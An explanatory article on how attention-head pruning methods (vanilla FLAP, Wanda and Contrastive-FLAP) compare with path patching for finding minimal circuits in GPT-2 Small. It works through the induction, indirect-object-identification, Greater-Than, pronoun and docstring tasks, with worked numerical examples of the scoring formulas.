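# Attention-head pruning for finding minimal circuits in transformer language models

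## What are attention heads, circuits and the tasks used to study them?

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs, while keeping as much of its performance as possible. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, a circuit is a small subset of a network's parts that accounts for one particular behaviour. Pruning a language model and finding a circuit are similar because both look for a smaller set of parts that can still perform well. A circuit, however, only has to perform a single task, and its parts must be the ones that carry out the computation.

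Attention heads are the units of a transformer language model that move information from earlier words to later ones. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) asked whether pruning, a method built to shrink models, can show which heads perform a computation. They concluded that pruning alone keeps more heads than a task needs, but that it can reduce the number of heads a slower causal method has to search.

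### How a transformer moves information

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 splits the name "Claire" into "Cl" and "aire". For each token, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, one of the works that started circuit research on language models. The stream begins as an embedding, a learned vector for the token. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately). Both read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely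 to come next.

The residual stream does no processing itself, and a layer can influence later layers only through what it adds to the stream. If x is the stream entering a layer with twelve heads, the stream after those heads is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). Removing one head therefore means dropping its term from the sum, which leaves the outputs of the other heads in that layer unchanged. Heads in later layers receive an altered stream, so their outputs can change.

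An attention head performs two separate computations. It first determines how much to attend to each token by forming a query from the current token and a key from each token up to and including it, comparing the query with the keys, and converting the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one. It then computes a value vector for each of those tokens, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. Each head handles only a few dimensions, often 64 or 128, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, so many heads can write to the same stream without interfering with one another.

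Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. Researchers label a head by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### Prompts, scores and ablation

Looking for the heads behind a task requires prompts where the task arises and prompts where it does not, usually in matched pairs. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the information the task depends on. If "Alex" replaces the second "John", for example, nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John.

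The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a wrong one, here L(Mary) − L(John). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 prompts of this kind, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

Ablation means replacing a head's output with something uninformative and measuring how the score changes. Three replacements are common. Suppose a head writes "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the prompt above.

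- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in place of the output, so the head writes nothing at all.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over many prompts with other names, so the head still writes "some name" but no longer "Mary".
- Resampling ablation puts in the head's output on one other prompt, say one about Tom and Anna, so the head writes "Anna".

Zero ablation is the closest to pruning, since a pruned head also adds nothing. The two share a history. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced head removal in 2019 by switching off the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time, and found that most contributed little.

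Zero ablation can mislead because zero is an arbitrary value. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the stream whatever the input. Later layers come to rely on that constant, so zeroing the head badly damages the model even though the head carries no information about the prompt. A head's output can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average and δ(x) varies with the input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). The choice of method affects how large a circuit appears. In the experiments of *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation. Researchers still use zero ablation widely,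 and *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) calls it both the standard per-head method and destructive.

Mean ablation also has a drawback, because researchers must choose which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues could not use their own task prompts because every one contains a repeated name. The average would have preserved that repetition, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, using the same template to keep the grammar constant. To score a circuit, Andersen and colleagues set every head outside it to its activation on the corrupted prompt, rather than an average, and report the share of the original logit difference that remains.

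Wang and colleagues also proposed three standards for a circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Completeness requires the circuit to contain every component the model uses for the task, including backups. Minimality requires it to contain no unnecessary components. Pruning is designed to achieve something close to faithfulness, but Andersen and colleagues criticise it for falling short on minimality.

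### Induction

Induction is the simplest of the tasks. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model predicts "sat on the mat". The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues worked it out in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

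Consider "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", which should continue with "aire".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. At "aire" it reads "Cl" and adds to the stream a trace that "Cl" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "Cl". The query matches positions whose preceding token was "Cl", and because of the trace left in step 1, the key at "aire" fits.
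3. The induction head attends to "aire" and copies it to the final position, which raises the logit of "aire" as the next token.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because an earlier layer has to alter the key before the induction head reads it. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

Because the rule works for any A and B, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit. They also suspect that induction heads drive most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. They have strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence in large models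 with MLP blocks.

The induction example above also shows how ablation can miss a head's contribution. Besides plain zeroing, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes a version that records every attention pattern during a normal run, then reuses those patterns in a second run while one head's output is set to zero. This preserves the head's effect on the attention of later heads. The previous-token head in the example contributes only through that effect, so it would appear to contribute nothing under this test.

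Previous-token heads and induction heads do not come in fixed pairs. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to match images with labels. Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and three previous-token heads fed them as a group. The model reached about 98% accuracy when the strongest induction head was the only head left on in its layer, and also when it was the only one switched off. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so judging heads only by removing them one at a time would have missed nearly all of them.

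The task needs both induction heads and previous-token heads, but they differ in a way that matters for pruning. An induction head shows its characteristic pattern only when a token repeats, and Andersen and colleagues call such heads context-sensitive. A previous-token head attends to the previous token regardless of the text, on both clean and corrupted prompts.

### Indirect object identification

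Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task in the prompt about Mary and John. John is the subject of the second clause, and the model has to supply Mary, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a short rule solves it: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, then worked backwards from the output using path patching, a causal method that swaps a head's output along a chosen route. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%), which they sort into seven kinds.

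| Kind of head | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final token | the second "John" |
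| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final token | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final token | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final token | varies |

The circuit first detects the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads do this directly by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads do it in two steps. Previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John" (here "went") as preceded by "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" find that mark. The induction heads' output indicates where "John" first appeared rather than predicting "went", a use that Wang and colleagues had not expected and did not trace in detail.

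S-inhibition heads (S for subject) collect this information at the second "John" and bring it to the end of the prompt, where they write into the name mover heads' queries and turn those heads' attention away from "John". They send two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning the model gave "John" the higher logit.

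In the last step, name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed names through the heads' weights as if each head attended only to the name. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Ranking heads by how much they help can miss the two remaining kinds. Negative name mover heads also attend to the right name but lower its logit. The researchers guess that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. A method that keeps only the heads that raise the score would tend to remove them, although the model uses them. Backup name mover heads contribute little until an experimenter disables the regular name movers, and then they take over.

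An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the claim that the model relies on detecting the repeated name. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have come up with such prompts without knowing the circuit.

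The circuit also includes only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running when they tested it. GPT-2 Small could still do the task when they disabled any single MLP block other than the first, but it failed when they disabled all the later blocks together.

GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the IOI task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because its single-token answers are easy to score, its templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare with.

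### Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and docstrings

Andersen and colleagues test pruning on induction, IOI and three other tasks. In the Greater-Than task, the model should continue "The war lasted from 1873 to 18" with a number above 73. The corrupted prompt changes the starting year to 1801, so almost any two-digit ending is valid. In the gendered-pronoun task, the correct next word after "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" is "she" rather than "he", and the corrupted prompt replaces "So Emily" with "That person". In the docstring task, the model fills in the documentation of a Python function, and the correct answer is the next argument in the function's definition. The corrupted prompt changes the argument names so that the documentation and definition no longer match.

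## How does path patching produce the circuits that pruning is judged against?

Andersen and colleagues judge a pruned set of heads by comparing it with a reference circuit. They obtain the reference circuit by path patching, the head-swapping method that Wang and colleagues introduced to find the IOI circuit.

### Tracing a circuit backwards

Each experiment has a sender, the head under test, and a receiver, the part of the model the sender may influence. The search starts at the end of the model, so the first receiver is the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

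1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Choose a receiver, and choose one head from an earlier layer as the sender.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but put the sender's corrupted output in place of its clean one. Hold every other head at its clean output, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record the input that now reaches the receiver.
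4. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it run normally. The change in logit difference measures the sender's influence through this receiver.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible sender. Those with a large influence become the next receivers.

Holding the other heads fixed separates direct influence from indirect influence. In the IOI circuit, induction head 5.5 affects the S-inhibition heads, which affect the name movers, which affect the logits. If a researcher swapped 5.5's output and let everything recompute, the logit difference would fall, but this wouldn't show which route the effect took. With the other heads fixed, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and any MLP blocks on the way. That still leaves several routes, and *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* criticises path patching for ablating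 sets of paths that share edges instead of single paths.

Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. With the logits as receiver, swapping heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the name movers) cut the logit difference sharply, while swapping 10.7 and 11.10 (the negative name movers) raised it. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as receivers and found the four S-inhibition heads. They found duplicate-token and induction heads by using the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers, then found the previous-token heads by using the induction heads' keys.

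Researchers made many of the decisions in this process themselves. Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' values, because these heads appeared simply to copy names. They also did not trace the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to carry much about the task. They found the backup name movers only after disabling all three name movers, seeing the logit difference fall by just 5%, and running path patching again. They kept eight backups whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

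Activation patching is simpler than path patching but finds less of the circuit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored one head's clean output during a corrupted run and let all later parts of the model recompute. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. All the heads they detected belonged to the IOI circuit, but when they measured effects by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

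### Testing whole sets of paths

Path patching can also test an existing explanation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended it to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter and feeds all the others a different input. If the list is right, the output should stay the same.

They tried this on induction in a two-layer attention-only model with 16 heads. A score of 0% meant an explanation did no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% meant it reproduced the model's loss on every example. The textbook mechanism, in which one previous-token head feeds the induction heads, scored 28.2%. Adding paths that carry the same token's information through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and allowing the match to use three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The score reached 73.5%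 in the final version, which accounted for one induction head also copying earlier tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the current token had appeared before. A reference circuit for pruning omits all this detail because it only lists each head as in or out.

The corrupted prompt also determines which heads path patching can find. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%. Replacing the head's output with its output for a different number left the probability at 88.0%. They speculate that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, which is true of both prompts. Path patching misses a head that does the same thing on the clean and corrupted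 prompts, even if the model needs it, because swapping the head's output has no effect.

### Why the cost grows

Each receiver requires a separate experiment for every earlier head, and each experiment runs the model several times over many prompts. One round with the logits as receiver takes 144 experiments in GPT-2 Small and 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Each influential head then becomes the receiver in another round.

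If every head became a receiver, the search would cover 9,648 sender-receiver pairs in GPT-2 Small and about 706,000 in GPT-2 XL. The larger model has about eight times as many heads but 73 times as many pairs, and each run also takes more compute. Real searches cover far fewer pairs because most heads never become receivers, but Andersen and colleagues still run path patching on a pruned model to reduce the compute needed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes another shortcut, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the swaps from two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimates are only linear approximations.

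### The automatic version

Andersen and colleagues replace the researcher's judgement about which senders matter with two thresholds, building on Zhang and Nanda's standard-deviation rule. For each receiver, they collect the effects x of all earlier heads and keep a head if

|x| − |mean of x| > K × (standard deviation of x).

They try K values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The rule uses the absolute size of the effect, so heads that lower the right answer's score can also qualify.

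The threshold is stricter for early layers, where the effects are noisier. The method adds 2/√(l × H) to K, where l is the sender's layer, counted from one, and H is the number of heads per layer. In GPT-2 Small this adds 0.58 in the first layer and 0.17 in the last. With K = 2, a mean effect of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.14 in the first layer and 0.12 in the last.

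Some head will usually exceed a relative threshold even when all the effects are tiny, so the second threshold is a minimum effect, set at 0.001, 0.002, 0.01 or 0.02. If no sender exceeds this minimum, the method adds no heads for that receiver.

Testing four values for each of the two thresholds gives 16 settings per task. Andersen and colleagues choose the smallest resulting circuit that restores at least 75% of the original logit difference. If none does, they look for the best performance with as few heads as possible. They departed from the 75% rule for gendered pronouns, choosing a 5-head circuit that restores 74.74% although another setting gave a 9-head circuit that restores 96.99%. No setting reached 75% on the docstring task, and its reference circuit has 46 heads in one of their comparisons and 36 in another.

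In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) had already automated a similar search over edges, the connections between components. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing one edge at a time with its corrupted value. It permanently removes the edge if the replacement increases the difference from the full model's predictions by less than a set threshold. For Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small.

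Unlike ACDC, the automatic version of path patching leaves out MLP blocks. Earlier work, as Conmy and colleagues describe it, traced the comparison itself in Greater-Than to MLP blocks in late layers, so the eight heads in the Greater-Than reference can be only part of the mechanism.

### How firm is the reference?

Andersen and colleagues compared manual and automatic path patching on GPT-2 Small. The percentages below are the share of the original logit difference that each circuit restores.

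| Task | Manual circuit | Automatic circuit | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15 heads (76%) | 21 heads (97%) | 14 |
| Greater-Than | 8 heads (72%) | 8 heads (80%) | 6 |
| Gendered pronouns | 7 heads (80%) | 5 heads (75%) | 4 |
| Induction | 14 heads (86%) | 22 heads (93%) | 13 |
| Docstring | 23 heads (41%) | 36 heads (60%) | 22 |

On IOI and induction, the automatic search found all but one of the manual heads and added several more. The higher scores suggest that at least some of the additions help with the task. The choice of reference circuit still greatly affects any comparison. A pruning method that found exactly the 15 manual heads for IOI would include only 14 of the automatic circuit's 21 heads, a recall of 67%.

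Path patching has produced IOI circuits of 15, 21 and 26 heads in the same model. The 26-head circuit, found by Wang and colleagues, restores 87% of the logit difference, but this was measured with average activations in place of the heads outside the circuit, so the percentage is not directly comparable with those for the smaller circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

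The thresholds matter even more than the choice between manual and automatic search. These are five of the 16 settings:

| Minimum effect | K | IOI circuit | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 13 heads (27%) | 8 heads (49%) |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 19 heads (53%) | 8 heads (49%) |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 21 heads (97%) | 8 heads (49%) |
| 0.002 | 2.5 | 27 heads (106%) | 22 heads (93%) |
| 0.001 | 1 | 115 heads (114%) | 107 heads (95%) |

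The chosen IOI circuit comes from the third row and the chosen induction circuit from the fourth. On induction, the IOI setting would have kept 8 heads and about half the logit difference. The number of heads in the induction circuit depends mostly on the minimum effect. All eight settings with a minimum of 0.01 or 0.02 gave 8 heads, whatever the value of K, and all eight with a lower minimum gave at least 22.

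The 75% rule excludes the poorest of these circuits, and the IOI score changes little beyond about 27 heads. But the number of heads is a poor guide to a circuit's quality. Wang and colleagues also built a 13-head IOI circuit by hand, leaving out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and some of the weaker heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, whereas the 13 heads in the first row restore barely a quarter of that difference. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones, so they do not fully trust their own reference circuits.

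### How a circuit can exceed 100%

The percentage is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, and it can exceed 100% because some of the full model's heads reduce the logit difference. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 1, for a total of 4. A circuit that keeps heads adding 4.5 and leaves out all the heads that subtract scores 4.5/4, or about 113%.

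Something like this must happen with the 115-head IOI circuit. All 144 heads together give 100% by definition, and the circuit scores higher, so the other 29 heads must, on balance, lower the logit difference when they keep their normal activations instead of corrupted ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a milder case, in which an IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model.

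*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats 100%, the whole model's score, as the best possible faithfulness score, so a circuit that scores higher is not more faithful. By that standard, the 21-head IOI circuit at 97% is closer to the model's behaviour than the 115-head circuit at 114%. Even a circuit that scores exactly 100% can differ from the model on individual prompts, because scores that are too high on some prompts can cancel scores that are too low on others in the average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raise this objection to Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure, and recommend measures that count every deviation from the model as an error.

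## How do vanilla and contrastive pruning score attention heads?

Pruning needs far fewer model runs than path patching. It scores every head from the model's weights and from activations recorded in ordinary runs, then removes the heads with the lowest scores. Vanilla pruning uses activations only from clean prompts, while contrastive pruning uses the difference between activations on clean and corrupted prompts.

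### Early studies of head pruning

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from two trained models. One translated English into French and had 6 layers with 16 heads in each attention block. The other was BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first zeroed one head's output at a time. In the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of 96 heads, and four of those eight removals improved it.

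They then removed all but one head from a single layer. In BERT this caused no significant loss, whichever layer they chose. Most layers of the translation model also worked with one head, but the last layer of attention from the French output to the English input did not. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from about 36.

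Neither experiment shows how many heads can go at once across the whole model. To find out, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a mask ξₕ, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. They scored the head by how strongly the loss L (the model's prediction error) responds to the mask:

Iₕ = average over x of |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ| = average over x of |Attₕ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Attₕ(x)|.

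Attₕ(x) is the head's output on input x. A head scores highly if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to that output. The absolute value is taken before averaging because a head can help on one example and hurt on another. Without it, effects of +2 and −2 would average to zero, and the head would seem unimportant.

About 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could be removed in order of this score with no noticeable loss in performance, but removing more caused a sharp drop. Although most heads were dispensable individually, both models needed to keep the majority of them to avoid this drop.

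Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used training to find which heads the model didn't need. They gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and penalised every gate that stayed open. On English-to-Russian translation, they removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. Specialised heads, which have a consistent and often linguistic role, were removed last.

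Later papers disagree about what Voita and colleagues found for positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring token and include previous-token heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that these heads were among the least important. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, count them among the specialised heads, which would put them among the last to be pruned. The second reading fits better with Voita and colleagues' own summary, in which the most important heads are also the most confident.

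*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one theoretical reason why pruning can remove so many heads. In its simplified attention model, with H heads and F hidden features in the data, about H − F heads can be removed without a significant loss, so the model needs roughly one head per feature. With eight heads and three features, for example, about five could be removed.

All of this work concerns general performance, such as translating a whole test set. A head that matters little there could still be essential to the single behaviour that a circuit covers. The 2019 methods also need gradients or extra training. To reduce computation, Andersen and colleagues used scores that need only forward passes.

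### Scoring single weights with Wanda

Magnitude pruning, the standard older method, removes the smallest weights. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain its weakness using a neuron with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, while x₁ is usually about 100 and x₂ about 1. Magnitude pruning removes w₁ because it is smaller, although w₁x₁ contributes about 50 to the output and w₂x₂ only about 2. Such cases arise in large language models because a few features are about 100 times larger than the rest.

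Their method, Wanda (short for "weights and activations"), therefore multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖.

Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i. ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in a set of sample texts. If the texts contain only two tokens, and input j is 3 on one and 4 on the other, the norm is 5.

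Wanda's score measures how much one output of a layer would change if one weight were removed. Removing Wᵢⱼ changes output i by Wᵢⱼ times input j at every token, and the norm of that change over all tokens is exactly |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖. The score does not measure how the change affects later layers.

Sun and colleagues estimate the norms from 128 text sequences. They compare each weight only with the other weights that feed the same output, and remove the same share from each group. When they removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. With magnitude pruning of half the weights, it fell to 46.9%.

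Wanda removes individual weights rather than whole heads, so applying it to heads means adding up the scores of all the weights in each head. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) does this for a head's query, key, value and output weights. It compares this sum with several other scores, including a gradient score and one of its own that uses the weights but no text. The ranking of the methods varied by model.

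| Model, share of heads removed | Wanda summed over heads | Weights only | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, 50% | 103.8 | 71.3 | 64.7 |
| OPT-6.7B, 12.5% | 42.5 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| Mistral-7B, 50% | 552.8 | 1072 | 54.1 |

The numbers are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. (For RoBERTa-base, which fills in missing words, they are a variant called pseudo-perplexity.) The weights-only score did better than the activation-based one on two of these models and much worse on the third. So a low score is only a rough guide to whether a head can be removed, even when the aim is just to preserve general performance.

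### Scoring whole heads with FLAP

Andersen and colleagues adapt FLAP, which removes whole attention heads from the start. An, Zhao and colleagues introduced FLAP in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023).

A head's result passes through a weight matrix on its way to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix. Each of the 768 inputs is called a channel and has its own column of weights. Removing a head means removing its 64 channels and their columns.

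An and colleagues noticed that some channels hardly vary from one text to another. Such a channel is easy to replace, because its average value is a good stand-in for its actual value. After pruning, they add a fixed vector (a bias) to the layer's output, equal to what the removed channels would have contributed at their average values. What matters is then how much a channel fluctuates around its average, which gives the score

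Sⱼ = (variance of channel j) × ‖Wⱼ‖²,

where Wⱼ is the column of weights for channel j.

FLAP's score measures a different quantity from Wanda's. Suppose channel A has the values 10, 10, 10 and 10 on four samples, channel B has 1, −1, 1 and −1, and both weight columns have a norm of 1. Channel A has a norm of 20 and a variance of 0, while channel B has a norm of 2 and a variance of 1.33. Pruning by norm removes B and keeps A, while FLAP removes A and keeps B. Removing A doesn't change the output on these samples because the bias supplies the missing 10s, but without the bias every sample would lose 10.

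As in the earlier discussion of ablation, a head's output is a constant part μ plus a varying part δ(x). FLAP's variance depends only on δ(x), while a norm depends on both parts. Pruning a head amounts to mean ablation if the bias is included and zero ablation if it isn't.

To turn channel scores into a ranking of heads, An and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Run the model on sample texts (1,024 by default) and compute a score for every channel.
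2. Within each layer, subtract the layer's average score and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Combine the standardised scores of the channels that belong to the same head.
4. Rank the heads of all layers together and remove those at the bottom until the model reaches the desired sparsity.

FLAP can also remove neurons from MLP blocks. An and colleagues then rescale the scores because heads and neurons have different numbers of weights.

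The second step is necessary because raw scores vary greatly in size between layers. Suppose the channels in one layer average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and those in another average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A channel scoring 120 in the first layer gets a standardised score of 1, while a channel scoring 2 in the second gets a standardised score of 2 and ranks higher. The drawback is that a head's score depends on the other heads in its layer. The standardised scores in every layer average zero, so even a layer in which all the heads matter will have some with negative scores.

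An and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately by removing half the structure of LLaMA-7B, which had a perplexity of 12.62 before pruning. All the results in this table include the bias.

| Score | Same share removed everywhere | Ranked across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Norm × weights (as in Wanda) | 84.79 | 34.09 |
| Variance only | 55.41 | 33.33 |
| Variance × weights (FLAP) | 57.57 | 31.80 |

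Ranking across layers helped far more than the choice of score. When An and colleagues ranked across layers, the three scores gave results within about 2.3 points of each other. The bias probably also made a large difference, since their structured version of Wanda had a perplexity of 366.43 at the same sparsity.

### How Andersen and colleagues adapt FLAP

In their main experiments on GPT-2 Small, Andersen and colleagues compute vanilla scores on 200 clean prompts per task. They use FLAP's ranking of heads without its bias, because they want to know which heads the method selects rather than to repair a smaller model. Leaving out the bias does not change the selection, since An and colleagues compute it only after choosing what to remove.

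Removing a head that adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt affects the circuit's performance less than it would in ordinary pruning. When Andersen and colleagues test a pruned set, the removed heads keep their corrupted activations, so that vector is still present.

The paper doesn't make clear whether its vanilla score is FLAP's variance or a norm like Wanda's. It describes passing clean prompts through the FLAP algorithm, which suggests variance. But it also says that high-scoring heads have larger weights or larger input activations, which fits a norm better, and its formula for the contrastive version uses a norm.

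Two pruned models can predict general text about equally well and still keep different heads. The similar perplexities in An and colleagues' comparison therefore don't show that the choice of scoring method is unimportant for finding circuits, where the goal is to identify the heads involved.

### Two formulas for Contrastive-FLAP

Andersen and colleagues call their contrastive method Contrastive-FLAP. Its purpose is to protect heads that become active only when the task arises. If a head does the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts, subtracting one activation from the other leaves almost nothing. If the head responds to the information that the corrupted prompt lacks, a difference remains. (Contrastive causal head gating, a method based on learned gates, uses the word "contrastive" in another sense.)

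The formula in the main text is

S = |W| × ‖X_clean − X_corrupted‖.

Contrastive pruning subtracts the two prompts' activations position by position and then takes the norm of the difference. The prompts must therefore have the same number of tokens. In the gendered-pronoun task, the clean prompt begins with the filler word "So" so that "So Emily" takes up as many positions as "That person".

The algorithm in their appendix works in a different order. It computes a complete set of scores on the clean prompts and another on the corrupted prompts, then takes the absolute difference between the two:

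S = |score on clean prompts − score on corrupted prompts|.

These formulas can give very different answers. One example has three heads with one channel each, recorded at two token positions, with all the weights equal to 1.

| Head | Clean | Corrupted | Vanilla score (norm) | Norm of activation difference | Difference between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
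| Switching on | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing direction | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |

For the steady head, the vanilla score is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and both contrastive scores are 0 because nothing changes. The head that switches on scores 2 under every formula. The third head is equally active on both prompts but at different positions. Its activation difference is (3, −3), which has norm √18 ≈ 4.24, but its score is 3 on both prompts, so the difference between the scores is 0.

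Pruning all but one head would leave the steady head under the vanilla score, the head that changes direction under the main-text formula, and the head that switches on under the appendix algorithm.

Before any standardisation, the appendix's contrastive score cannot exceed the main-text score, because |‖a‖ − ‖b‖| ≤ ‖a − b‖ for any two vectors a and b. The appendix formula can give a low score to a head whose activations change a great deal, but it cannot give a high score to a head whose activations barely change.

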